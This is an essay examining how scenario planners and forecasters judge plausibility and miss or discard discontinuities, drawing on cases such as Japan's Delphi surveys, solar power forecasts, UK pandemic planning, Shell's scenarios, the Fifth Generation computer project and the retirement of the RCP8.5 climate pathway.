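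*Global Discontinuity* describes a similar pattern in environmental scenarios. In the 1990s the Global Scenario Group, an international team of researchers, worked with three families of futures: "Conventional Worlds", in which present structures survive, "Barbarization", in which societies decay, and "Great Transitions" to a better civilisation. Later projects borrowed these categories but, in the paper's view, mostly toned down their content. Some researchers urged colleagues designing the social and economic storylines behind today's climate scenarios to include faster technological change than expected and radical political shifts, but the paper finds that this advice was largely not acted on. The paper mentions AI only briefly, as one possible source of disruption.

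The paper names two causes of the neglect, besides political caution and the limits of mathematical models, that are closer to judgments of plausibility. One is a belief that history moves gradually and that shocks average out in the long run. The other is scientific reticence, the habit of demanding strong proof before publishing a dramatic claim. The paper bases both on its writers' collective experience rather than a count. It argues that unbroken continuity is itself "arguably the least plausible" future. That may be true of the coming century as a whole, but a planner still has to choose which break to write about, and each particular break may be quite unlikely.

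### What futurists do in meetings

Counts of finished scenarios leave out the arguments that produced them. Between 2001 and 2005, two Dutch researchers observed these arguments at government planning agencies, recording meetings, collecting emails and interviewing staff. In *Dealing with prognostic uncertainty*, van Asselt, Mesman and van 't Klooster (2007) found that futurists liked the idea of discontinuity early in a project but increasingly dismissed radical futures as "exotic, implausible or unrealistic" as the work went on.

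In one meeting, eight futurists discussed scenarios spanning about forty years. One insisted that "the historical trends should be a yardstick" and called scenarios that broke with them implausible. The others objected, and one asked why new circumstances should always fit current trends. Yet when a colleague asked one of the objectors whether a certain idea was realistic, the objector replied, "Historically, it isn't". Another, who had rejected trend forecasting, said that a scenario became less realistic the further it moved from the average trend.

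This is the best direct evidence of a plausibility filter. The futurists had heard the radical ideas and said they dropped them because they were implausible. It also supports the suspicion behind Derbyshire's experiment that people who avoid the language of prediction may still judge futures by how often similar things have happened before.

Other habits had a similar effect. The futurists consulted colleagues and outside institutes to find numbers everyone could support, and one of them noticed that this removed the edges of the uncertainty ranges. In another exchange, one futurist admitted that the effects on health and ecosystems were poorly understood. A colleague pointed to a norm agreed in Europe and said that they had "got rid of that very large uncertainty". Van Asselt and colleagues call the overall result "certainification", in which a project begins by stressing how uncertain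 the future is and ends with a confident account of it.

At a workshop, 18 futurists considered their own attitude to risk and agreed that it was that of a manager, who focuses on careful control and keeping a system within its limits. The researchers concluded from the workshop's output that people with this attitude tend to neglect shocks and the risks of new technologies, such as genetic modification. The futurists would presumably have neglected a new kind of AI too.

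The study covers only a few agencies in one country more than twenty years ago. It doesn't count the futures that staff rejected or track whether any came true, so it can't rule out that the futurists were rejecting bad ideas.

### Does plausibility admit more than probability?

Many scenario planners would say that every probable future is plausible, but many plausible futures are not probable. Sergio Urueña puts this briefly in *Understanding 'plausibility'* (2019): "'The plausible' subsumes 'the probable'." On this view, a team that asks for plausible futures will consider more of them than a team that asks for probable ones. Ramírez and Selin think the argument over the two terms has lasted so long because it stands in for other disagreements. People who want numbers, predictions and a science of the future tend to prefer probability, while people who regard scenario planning as a qualitative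 art tend to prefer plausibility.

The most developed defence comes from Derbyshire, the lead researcher of the 2021 experiment. *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* (Derbyshire, 2017) draws on the British economist G. L. S. Shackle, who had two objections to using probability for big decisions.

The first concerns decisions that cannot be repeated. A gambler can learn a coin's odds by tossing it many times, but a government that builds a new weapon provokes its rivals into building others, so it never faces the same choice again. Shackle called such decisions "crucial". There is no series of similar cases from which to calculate the odds. Supporters of subjective probability answer that a probability can express a person's degree of belief, which doesn't require such a series.

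Shackle's second objection, about additivity, also applies to them. Suppose a planner gives three futures probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and then a colleague thinks of a fourth that seems to deserve 10%. To keep the total at 100%, the planner has to cut the first three to 45%, 27% and 18%. Shackle thought this absurd, because nothing had happened to make those three less believable.

Shackle proposed scoring each future by how surprised one would be if it happened, from zero for something perfectly possible to a maximum for something that seems impossible. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so three rival futures can all score zero, and so can a fourth that someone thinks of tomorrow. For each strategy, the decision-maker then concentrates on the one gain and the one loss that most attract attention, given their size and potential surprise. Derbyshire saw a close match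 with scenario planning, where participants also look for two extreme but plausible outcomes. Shackle himself wrote to Shell's chief economist, Michael Jefferson, of an "essential unity" between his theory and scenario planning.

Defenders of probability have a fair reply to the additivity problem. The planner could have reserved 10% from the start for "something else" and assigned it to the fourth future when it turned up, leaving the other probabilities unchanged. Shackle answered that such a reserve only admits that the list is incomplete. That is true, but the admission is useful, since the planner has at least estimated the chance of a future that isn't on the list.

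The specialists in Tetlock's exercises did roughly what Shackle recommended. They raised the probability of one future without lowering the probabilities of its rivals, so their estimates added up to more than 100% and could not all be right. This is harmless and probably helpful when people are thinking up futures, but it becomes a problem when somebody has to divide a budget among them.

Shackle's scale may not help much with discontinuities, either. Its users rate a future by how much it would surprise them if it happened and they still saw the world as they do now. A future that conflicts with their current beliefs will therefore score as very surprising, and so as implausible. They can add a new future without making the others less plausible, but how seriously they take it still depends on what they know now. The Dutch futurists had much the same difficulty with the past.

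By 2025 Derbyshire was arguing that plausibility ties people to existing knowledge much as probability does, and that the instructions should ask for surprising outcomes instead. However, the experiment does not refute Urueña's claim that "the plausible" covers more than "the probable". That claim is about the outer limit of what people find plausible, and participants had to name one plausible value, not the highest they could accept. The experiment does undermine the practical hope that asking for "plausible" outcomes will by itself lead people well beyond what they think likely. It led them slightly further for house prices, and the data for deaths are too noisy to show whether it did.

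Both sides also tend to confuse "probable" with "probabilistic". A probable event is a likely one, so the word excludes surprises by definition. A probabilistic forecast doesn't have to exclude anything, because it can give a breakthrough a 2% chance alongside a baseline with 70%. A workshop on plausible futures has to either include the breakthrough or exclude it, so it may leave out possibilities that a forecast could keep.

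Jefferson's experience at Shell, by contrast, suggests that attaching probabilities to scenarios can narrow what people consider. He recalled that the company chose not to do so in the 1970s because participants then lost interest in studying the unlikely scenarios, including those that could do great damage. If he was right, people may neglect an AI breakthrough labelled 2% likely even when the report includes it. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same scenario, showing the probability to only one, and comparing how much work each group puts into it.

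## Which technological breaks did governments and companies miss?

The Dutch futurists dropped radical ideas as projects went on, but nobody checked later whether any of those ideas came true. Researchers have done that kind of check on several large sets of old forecasts.

A set of forecasts needs two scores, precision and recall. Suppose a panel lists 100 innovations. Forty-five of them arrive, and so do 60 others that the panel never mentioned. Precision, the share of the list that came true, is 45%. Recall, the share of actual innovations that were on the list, is 45 out of 105, or 43%. A plausibility filter lowers recall when it removes breaks that later happen. Most scoring studies measure precision, because it is much easier to find an old list of forecasts than a complete list of what happened.

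The cases below also differ in how governments and companies missed the break. In some cases nobody had thought of it, in some people considered it and discarded it at a particular step, and in others they foresaw it but did little.

### American forecasts before the Second World War

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from that period with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field made no difference.

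Wise found that predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. This is some evidence against the view that forecasters habitually underrate change, since their predictions of continuity would then fail more often. But Wise could score only predictions that someone had made, so the results leave out any break that nobody wrote about.

*Technological Trends and National Policy*, a 1937 report to President Franklin Roosevelt, was the largest official exercise of the period. It ran to 450,000 words, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*. The sociologist William Ogburn directed its research, having already led President Hoover's committee on social trends (*Innovation Without the Word*, 2013).

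The physicist Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the laser, looked back at the report in a 1993 lecture, *Surprise and Sociology in Multi-Disciplinary Sciences*. Townes (1993) credits the experts with stressing plant breeding, more efficient rotating machinery, and synthetic petrol and rubber, but they left out antibiotics, nuclear energy, jet aircraft, rockets, radar, the transistor, computers and the laser. The panel did very badly on this informal test of recall, meaning the share of major breakthroughs it foresaw.

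The omissions have different causes, though. The transistor and the laser depended on research that scientists had not yet done. Radar was a military secret. Alexander Fleming had published his work on penicillin about eight years earlier. The experts could have found it, so its absence looks like a failure of horizon scanning.

The cases of rockets and nuclear energy are closer to examples of a plausibility filter. Students at the California Institute of Technology were building rockets at the time, and Townes knew of the work only because two friends were involved. The students' sponsor, the aeronautical engineer Theodore von Kármán, took rockets seriously but thought science fiction had discredited the subject. The students were therefore warned to keep quiet, and the information never reached a panel that might have rejected it.

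Leading physicists had considered nuclear energy and dismissed it. Ernest Rutherford had called the prospect of power from atoms "moonshine" a few years earlier, and an American scientist praised him for halting "wild, unbridled speculation". Townes guesses that this influenced the panel. Rutherford's view was reasonable on the evidence of the day, but that evidence changed when researchers discovered nuclear fission a year after the report.

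Townes's list is one physicist's reading and not entirely reliable. He counts genetic engineering among the things that arrived within the report's 25-year horizon, but scientists first spliced genes in the 1970s. He also doubted that many people in 1937 could have written a better report.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Kahn and Wiener built *The Year 2000* around a "surprise-free" baseline of long-running trends. They also listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright scored this list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002).

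*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts were judged accurate. Eight technical experts independently rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more. They printed a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between

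1/(1 + 5) = 17% and 5/(5 + 1) = 83%

If every item on the main list was more likely than every item on the second, each item on the main list needed a probability above 83%, so at least 83 of the 100 should have come true on average. Muehlhauser concludes that the pair were hugely overconfident, but acknowledges that their wording could support a milder reading.

These errors are the opposite of the one that critics of plausibility filters describe. Kahn and Wiener listed radical technologies despite using a surprise-free baseline, and most of the items on their list, including human hibernation, had not arrived by 2000. The baseline may have had more effect on their political forecasts. The book's economic tables project Soviet output to 2000, but the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

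About 80% of the forecasts for computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. Albright asks whether Moore's law had made computing more predictable, and it may well have, since an analyst who trusted the trend did not have to foresee a discontinuity. The judges also rated the forecast of many uses for lasers among the four best. Nobody could have listed lasers in 1937, but by 1967 they had existed for seven years and their spread was fairly easy to predict.

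Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same 100 innovations, so it is hard to know how difficult the forecasts were. Many items were also vague. The judges rated only the listed items, so their scores don't show what Kahn and Wiener left out.

### Japan's national surveys

Japan has the longest record: since 1971, its government has surveyed experts roughly every five years on technologies that might arrive in the next thirty years. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which respondents answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. Panels of experts later judged which of the technologies had arrived.

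Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, puts the share for the first five surveys at around 70%, counting topics that were only partly realised. The results look less impressive in the breakdown by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering. 未来工学研究所's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives these figures for roughly twenty years after each survey:

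| Survey | Topics in survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (1971) | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 2nd (1977) | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 3rd (1982) | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 4th (1987) | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 5th (1992) | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The experts did not necessarily get worse, because the topics also changed. Respondents expected 24% of the topics in the first survey to happen fairly soon, compared with under 2% in the fifth. Later surveys also had more topics about how widely a technology would spread, which judges find hard to mark as simply true or false.

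"Partly realised" is a broad category. One topic in the fifth survey was that human efforts would help balance the Earth's heat budget by 2016. The panel marked it partly realised in 2009, when the planet was still warming. A later check, 未来工学研究所's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covered 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys and again found that about 70% had been at least partly realised.

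The surveys got the uses of the internet roughly right, but not the technology. Respondents in 1971 foresaw a worldwide network for travel and hotel reservations by 1980 and direct access to overseas databanks by 1987. In 1992 the experts still expected almost every country to be linked by 2004 through ISDN, a digital telephone standard that other technologies overtook. Judges attributed around 30% of the unrealised topics from the fourth and fifth surveys to a rival technology. Some of those forecasts must have failed because of a technological break that the experts did not foresee.

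Cloning is the clearest miss. In the sixth survey, experts forecast that scientists would become able to clone livestock from body cells in 2015. They had answered just before February 1997, when scientists announced Dolly the sheep, cloned in that way. The experts got the timing wrong, but nobody had discarded the idea. The 1971 survey had included a similar technique for laboratory animals, with a forecast of 2000.

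Yokoo blames the surveys' use of the median date, which has half the answers on either side and so can hide a minority who were right. The summary sheets also show the range containing the middle half of the answers, but if a fifth of the experts had expected cloning within three years, their answers would still have fallen outside it.

The second round may add to the problem. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that repeating the questionnaire narrowed the range for about half of the topics and moved the expected date later for about 20%. The number of respondents fell from 4,309 to 1,933 between rounds, so some of the change may be due to people dropping out rather than changing their minds.

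Dolly was one of many advances in biology that came earlier than experts expected. In the fifth survey, respondents expected 46 life-science topics to be realised after 2010, but the panel judged that 29 of them had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics arrived early. Yokoo thinks that Delphi surveys are generally unsuited to predicting discontinuous advances, and warns against assuming that difficult biology must take a long time. The panels were generous in judging topics "partly realised", so the figure of 29 probably overstates how much the experts underestimated the pace of progress.

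### Solar power

Energy forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power year after year. In its 2010 central scenario, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, projected about 180 gigawatts of installed solar panels worldwide by 2024. The world passed that figure around the beginning of 2015 and had more than ten times as much by the end of 2024. Later editions of the IEA's outlook raised the starting point, but for years they still showed annual installations levelling off.

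The IEA's defence is that these scenarios follow from stated government policies and are not forecasts. This is a fair point about installations, which depended heavily on subsidies in Germany and on Chinese industrial policy. It is less convincing for costs. Way, Ives, Mealy and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was as high as 6%, but costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over a decade the difference is large:

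- at 2.6% a year, 0.974^10 = 77% of the original cost remains
- at 15% a year, 0.85^10 = 20% remains

Solar power was not a discontinuity. Its costs had been falling quickly for decades, and the modellers would have done better to extend the trend. Instead, when they set the baseline, they replaced the steep historical curve with a gentler one that presumably seemed more reasonable. Critics of baselines usually complain of the opposite error, that planners trust trends too much.

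### A scan that looked for obscure topics

The annual horizon scan in conservation has a better record, although its own organisers assessed it. William Sutherland, a zoologist at the University of Cambridge, and an international group began the scan in 2009 by choosing 15 emerging issues that might affect wildlife. Sutherland and colleagues reviewed the progress of those issues in *Ten years on* (2019). Microplastic pollution, lab-grown meat and the use of mobile devices to monitor the environment had all gone from receiving little attention to being widely discussed.

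The scan's rules probably helped. Participants score each issue partly on how unfamiliar it is, so a topic that most experts already accept is at a disadvantage. In a typical scenario workshop, unfamiliarity makes an idea harder to defend. But the scan has an easier task, because it flags an issue as worth watching without giving a date or probability, and the issue counts as a success if it becomes more important. A list of 15 issues also does little harm if half of them fade away, whereas an army or a health service would spend a good deal preparing for all 15.

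### Severe, but the wrong kind

The UK COVID-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Although it concerns disease rather than technology, this is the clearest official finding on how choosing a worst case can narrow planning.

British risk assessments describe each danger through a reasonable worst case, the most severe version that planners still treat as plausible. For pandemic influenza they assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die. With 65.6 million people, that gives

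65.6 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 820,000 deaths

Planners could thus imagine a catastrophe, but they treated new infectious diseases as a separate and much smaller risk. In the public risk register of 2017, they estimated that an outbreak of such a disease could cause up to 100 deaths. COVID-19, which belonged to this category, later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, a toll on the scale of the influenza scenario.

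The Inquiry criticised the reliance on a single scenario and found that it had shaped the whole response. Officials had expected influenza to spread whatever they did, so they had planned mainly to cope with illness and death and had given much less thought to stopping transmission through mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine.

Officials had considered coronaviruses. SARS had spread to many countries in 2003, and in 2016 English health officials ran Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. But they applied a plausibility filter when they set an upper limit on how bad a coronavirus outbreak could be. They based that limit on outbreaks that other countries had contained, so they excluded a coronavirus that spread as easily as influenza. East Asian countries that had experienced SARS or MERS drew a different conclusion from those outbreaks.

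### Futures that planners set aside or left unused

Defence planning shows the same narrowing in a more orderly form. Before the Pentagon's 2001 strategy review, naval officer Sam Tangredi combined 36 studies of future security into a single baseline for the years to 2025. *All Possible Wars?* (Tangredi, 2000) identifies 16 points on which most of the studies agreed and nine on which there was no clear majority, and it covers wild cards in a separate chapter.

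This method filters futures by majority vote. Tangredi explained that a review involving many organisations with competing agendas needs a shared baseline, because otherwise each will justify its budget with a future of its own choosing. Tangredi kept dissenting views and wild cards in the document and recommended hedging against them. Nobody has scored the document's forecasts, so it is evidence of how a review treats unusual futures, but not of how often they come true.

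Planners may also include a future in work that nobody then uses. Because its requirements had rested mainly on one pair of wars, with Iraq and North Korea, the Pentagon set up a joint scenario process in 2002 that covered a wider range. But Fitzsimmons (2019), in *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon*, finds that the process influenced strategy less than intended, partly because its detailed data and formal procedures did not suit the way senior officials argue and bargain. The memoirs of three defence secretaries who served in those years do not mention it. This is an insider's diagnosis, based on Fitzsimmons's own work on the process and interviews with more than a dozen current and former officials. It suggests that a better plausibility filter would not have helped the Pentagon much, because the main problem was getting senior officials to use the scenarios.

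### Shell and the oil shock

The best-known success in scenario planning is a company's. In 1972 Shell's planners wrote six scenarios about economic growth, oil supply and oil prices. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005), in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, report that these foresaw a disruption of supply followed by a rise in prices, at a time when the industry was used to steady expansion. In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo during the Yom Kippur War, and the price of oil soared. (The article gives the date as October 1974.)

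Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work, described in *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 how the team persuaded managers. The team applied the plausibility test to the baseline by including a business-as-usual scenario and showing that it required three "miracles" at once. One was that producing countries would be happy to deplete their reserves to suit consumers. An oil shock then seemed believable because it followed from the producers' interests, even though nobody at Shell had predicted the 1973 war.

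Later Shell scenarios had a mixed record. In the early 1980s they allowed for a sharp fall in the oil price, to $18 a barrel by 1986 or 1987, and it did collapse in 1986. The 1982 set raised doubts about how long the Soviet Union would last, but the related scenario described a gradual opening of Central and Eastern Europe. Cornelius and colleagues acknowledge that Shell underestimated China's rise, the backlash against globalisation and the new scale of terrorism.

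Two of the three worked for Shell, and they picked the examples. A company that writes several contrasting scenarios every few years can usually find one that fits what happened. The hits would be stronger evidence if they appeared alongside a list of every break in the energy business since 1972, including those absent from all the scenarios. The hits were also mostly about prices and politics, and the oil shock doesn't show that the same planners would have spotted a new technology.

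There is little systematic evidence on companies. The European Environment Agency's review found only one study that measured whether firms using scenarios performed better. That study found that in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, firms that used scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital, but this may be because profitable firms have more money to spend on scenarios.

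### Kodak and AT&T

Kodak saw digital photography coming, although it is usually presented as a company that didn't. One of its engineers, Steven Sasson, built a digital camera there in 1975. In 1981 Kodak's head of market intelligence, Vincent Barabba, studied the threat and concluded that digital technology could replace film but that the company had about ten years to prepare. His forecast was good, if anything too early, but Kodak still filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

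Scholars disagree about what went wrong in between. Lucas and Goh (2009), in *Disruptive technology*, emphasise that Kodak's culture and middle managers were attached to film, which had high profit margins. That fits Ansoff's power filter, since those managers stood to lose from the change. Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business for several years, argues in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016) that managers understood the threat and invested in digital products. By 2005 Kodak was the leading seller of digital cameras in the United States. Shih thinks Kodak declined because standard electronic components let many firms make a decent camera, and none of them could earn what Kodak had earned from film.

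A plausibility filter did not remove the break on either account. The European Environment Agency's review cites research suggesting that managers may reject scenarios that identify a threat they have no workable response to. If Shih is right, Kodak was in roughly that position, and more confidence in the forecast would not have shown it how to keep its profits.

The evidence for a famous story about AT&T is fairly weak. The story is that in the early 1980s the American telephone company asked the consultancy McKinsey how many mobile phones there would be in 2000, was told 900,000, and stayed out of the market. The United States alone had about 110 million subscribers by the end of that year. In the usual source, a 1999 article in *The Economist*, the estimate is for the whole world, but in many later versions it is for the United States. The forecast was far too low either way, but the discrepancy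 is a reason for caution, and the original study does not seem to be public.

According to *The Economist*, the consultants pointed to heavy handsets, poor batteries, patchy coverage and high prices. They had considered mass use but rejected it because they assumed the faults of early equipment would persist. That would be a baseline error like the one over solar power, and it too concerns fast growth more than a break. But this error may not explain what AT&T did. When the company was broken up in 1984, its local cellular licences went to the new regional telephone companies. In 1994 it paid more than $11 billion to re-enter the cellular business by buying McCaw Cellular.

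### Hindsight and the choice of cases

People remember Kodak and AT&T because they ended badly, so these cases, like other famous surprises, can't be used to estimate an error rate. Critics who cite forecasters' underestimates of solar power are also choosing selectively, because forecasters were too optimistic about several other technologies in the same field.

Scored sets of forecasts avoid some of this problem because the researcher has to score every forecast in the set. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) set out to verify at least 400 forecasts and compare their accuracy by method, time frame and field. But even a sample that large cannot include ideas that a drafter deleted or a student was told not to mention.

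Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge what was foreseeable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who learned how it ended rated that ending as more likely than those who did not, even when asked to answer as if they had not known. A historian who reads Rutherford's "moonshine" after Hiroshima is subject to the same bias. The bias can also make forecasts look more accurate than they were, as it may have when Japanese panels looked at a vague topic from 1992 and recognised something that had since happened.

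In a fairer test, one group of historians could list the main technological breaks of a period without looking at any forecasts. A second group could then search earlier foresight documents, including drafts and minutes, for each break and record whether it was absent, rejected, badly timed or ignored. This would measure recall, and counting the rejected breaks would show how many of the misses a filter had caused.

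## When is it right to discard an unlikely future?

A planner who accepted every discontinuity forecast in the 1960s would have missed fewer of the real ones, but would also have prepared for cities lit by artificial moons and meals made from petroleum, both of which forecasters seriously predicted. How strict a plausibility filter should be depends on how common false forecasts like these are and how much harm comes from believing them.

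### Forecasts that promised too much

Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, collected failures of this kind in his 1989 book *Megamistakes*. He went through dozens of studies, including Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*, a 1966 exercise by the engineering company TRW, and predictions in *Newsweek* and *Business Week*. Only about 20% of the forecasts proved accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book. Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?* reports that in an earlier article, Schnaars and Conrad Berenson looked back over twenty years of technology forecasts and found that fewer than one in four had come true.

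Many of the errors were large. In 1972, for example, forecasters expected Goodyear's moving pavements to be a $6 billion business in the 1980s. Schnaars thought forecasters fell in love with a technology and forgot to ask who would buy it, at what price, and whether it was much better than what people already had. Those questions make a fairly good plausibility filter because they don't require the future to resemble the past.

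The 20% figure measures precision, not recall. It also comes largely from people writing about growth markets, who had reason to be enthusiastic. Forecasters also sometimes underestimate growth, as they did for years with solar power.

Timing also complicates the score. The 1989 review lists picture telephones and interactive television among the flops, and robots that mow lawns among the fantasies. All three are now ordinary products. The scale that Albright's judges used for Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations separated "not yet" from "just wrong", as Open Philanthropy explains, but a forecast in either category counted as inaccurate. That is reasonable if someone has to act on the date, because a company that built a picture-telephone network forty years too early would have lost its money, as would one that backed an impossible product.

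### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

The best-documented official bet on an AI discontinuity began in Tokyo in 1979, when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set up a committee to decide what kind of computer should follow the fourth generation, then current. Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo chaired it, and its members included managers from Oki Electric, Mitsubishi Electric and a bank, according to the planning report from JIPDEC, the computing centre that ran the study. The committee and its subcommittees deliberated extensively, meeting well over a hundred times before the government launched the project in 1982.

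*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces Koichi Furukawa's insider account of the plan. Ordinary computers carried out instructions one after another. The new machine would use about 1,000 processors at once and draw conclusions from facts and rules that a programmer supplied. MITI wanted it to make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. Workstations of the time managed about 100,000, so the target was a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase within ten years. Early descriptions also mention recognising continuous speech with 95% accuracy and translating between Japanese and English.

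The government spent about 54 billion yen over eleven years. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts this to about $417 million.

Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a June 1992 *New York Times* article, which reported that the project was "fizzling to a close". It had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japanese computer makers wanted, and the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that critics who had called the plan reckless were now complaining that it had fallen short.

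The engineers had come closer to the hardware target than this suggests. They built one machine with 512 processors and another with 256. Furukawa's figures imply roughly 200,000 inferences per second for each processor, so the larger machine could have reached about 100 million, the bottom of the target range, if its processors had worked together perfectly. MITI had planned for a break in computer design, but conventional chips kept improving along their old trend, and general-purpose workstations soon outperformed the project's special ones.

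Some people who knew the project well considered it a success. Bibel (1992) calls it outstanding in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, though he also explains that he had shared Fuchi's vision of logic-based computing since 1979. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) argues that commercial results are the wrong test because MITI had set out to fund basic research for the world's benefit. Furukawa's account supports this description of MITI's motive. The project was also not especially expensive as research, since a year's spending came to less than 1% of what Japan's electronics and communications industry spent on research and development. But MITI had also promised a particular kind of machine by a particular date, and the project failed by that standard.

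The reaction abroad is a clearer false alarm. Many American experts presented the project as a threat to their country's lead in computing. A group of companies formed a research consortium in Texas, and the Defense Department started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on machine intelligence, including tanks meant to navigate by themselves. That is more than twice what Japan spent on its project. Britain launched its own programme. Some of this money was well spent. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven thinks the project's main effect outside Japan was to change how governments organised research, and notes that European companies and universities had previously had very little contact.

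Computers that converse in plain language did arrive about thirty years after the project ended, and Tokyo Weekender draws a parallel between them and the project. Today's conversational computers rely on neural networks trained on huge amounts of text rather than on hand-written logical rules. An official would have been right to discard "conversational computers by 1992" but badly wrong to rule out the idea for good. A plausibility judgement about a technology therefore needs a date, and somebody has to revisit it.

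### Retiring the worst climate scenario

Climate researchers recently revisited a judgement of this sort. They can run only a few emissions pathways through their most detailed models, so every six or seven years an international group chooses a new set. For more than a decade, the highest-emissions pathway was RCP8.5 or its close successor, SSP5-8.5. In RCP8.5, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use increases fivefold.

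Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, drop emissions that high as "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new top pathways through the same simple climate model, with these results:

| Highest pathway | Published | Median warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
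|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2000 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.1°C |
| RCP8.5 | 2011 | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2017 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High | 2026 | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |

Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible pathway as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring". They call plausibility a subjective judgement and decline to give probabilities. They openly describe more or less the same probability cut-off that Derbyshire suspected scenario workshops of applying without stating it. They also admit that the future may fall outside their range.

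The cut looks justified. The researchers gave reasons that outsiders can check against data on coal, solar prices and emissions. They consulted about 80 advisers and opened drafts to public review. They also trimmed the optimistic end of the range, because the world can no longer avoid overshooting 1.5°C. *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the committee also thought the old pathway too extreme to be useful to policymakers, and that some participants had expected it to choose a higher replacement. Taylor had given the same two reasons, implausibility and uselessness, for excluding disruptive events from the Army's scenarios, but he offered much less evidence that the events were implausible.

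If anything, researchers discarded RCP8.5 late. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the pathway lay around the 90th percentile of published futures without new climate policy, so it was never likely. They attribute only about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between it and today's policies to real progress. The long underestimation of solar power probably helped keep the pathway in use, since a modeller who expects solar panels to stay expensive will find a century of coal more plausible. The same error about costs could thus lead modellers to miss solar's growth and to take longer to discard RCP8.5.

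Keeping the pathway caused problems. Many people presented it as "business as usual", and consultants and banks used projections from the same family as if they were predictions. When the researchers retired it, President Trump said the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) calls this claim false. Planners who keep an extreme future without saying how unlikely it is can lose credibility both while they use it and when they drop it.

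### Objections to the cut

Warming depends on more than emissions. The climate may be more sensitive than the central estimate suggests, or warming soils and oceans may absorb less carbon. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, from IAMC, the consortium of modellers who build emissions pathways, warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. JBA Risk Management's *CMIP7 and the future of climate scenarios* likewise notes that a hot climate studied under an abandoned pathway may remain relevant to a risk analyst. Spratt (2026), in *Avoiding 'worse-case' climate warming is big news. But is it true?*, criticises the headlines for missing that the climate may still be heading for dangerous warming.

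Whether it is right to discard a future also depends on the time horizon. Hausfather's figures give the new High pathway about a 60% chance of passing 4°C by 2150. Much of the warming that the scenarios no longer show for 2100 appears by then.

An implausible pathway can also be useful as a test. In *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), Gavin Schmidt, who regards the update as routine, gives the example of Greenland. When researchers ran ice-sheet models with RCP8.5, none showed the ice melting as fast as it actually was. If a model responds too weakly, an exaggerated input may give a more realistic output. Extreme runs also make the effects of warming easier to distinguish from natural variation.

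Other critics think the new ceiling may still be too high. Pielke, who has long objected to RCP8.5, emphasises that High is an exploratory scenario, not a reference case. In a reply to Schmidt's post, he pointed out that it assumes the world will burn considerably more fossil fuel than its known reserves contain. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge this but say the total is well below estimates of what companies might extract with better technology or at higher prices.

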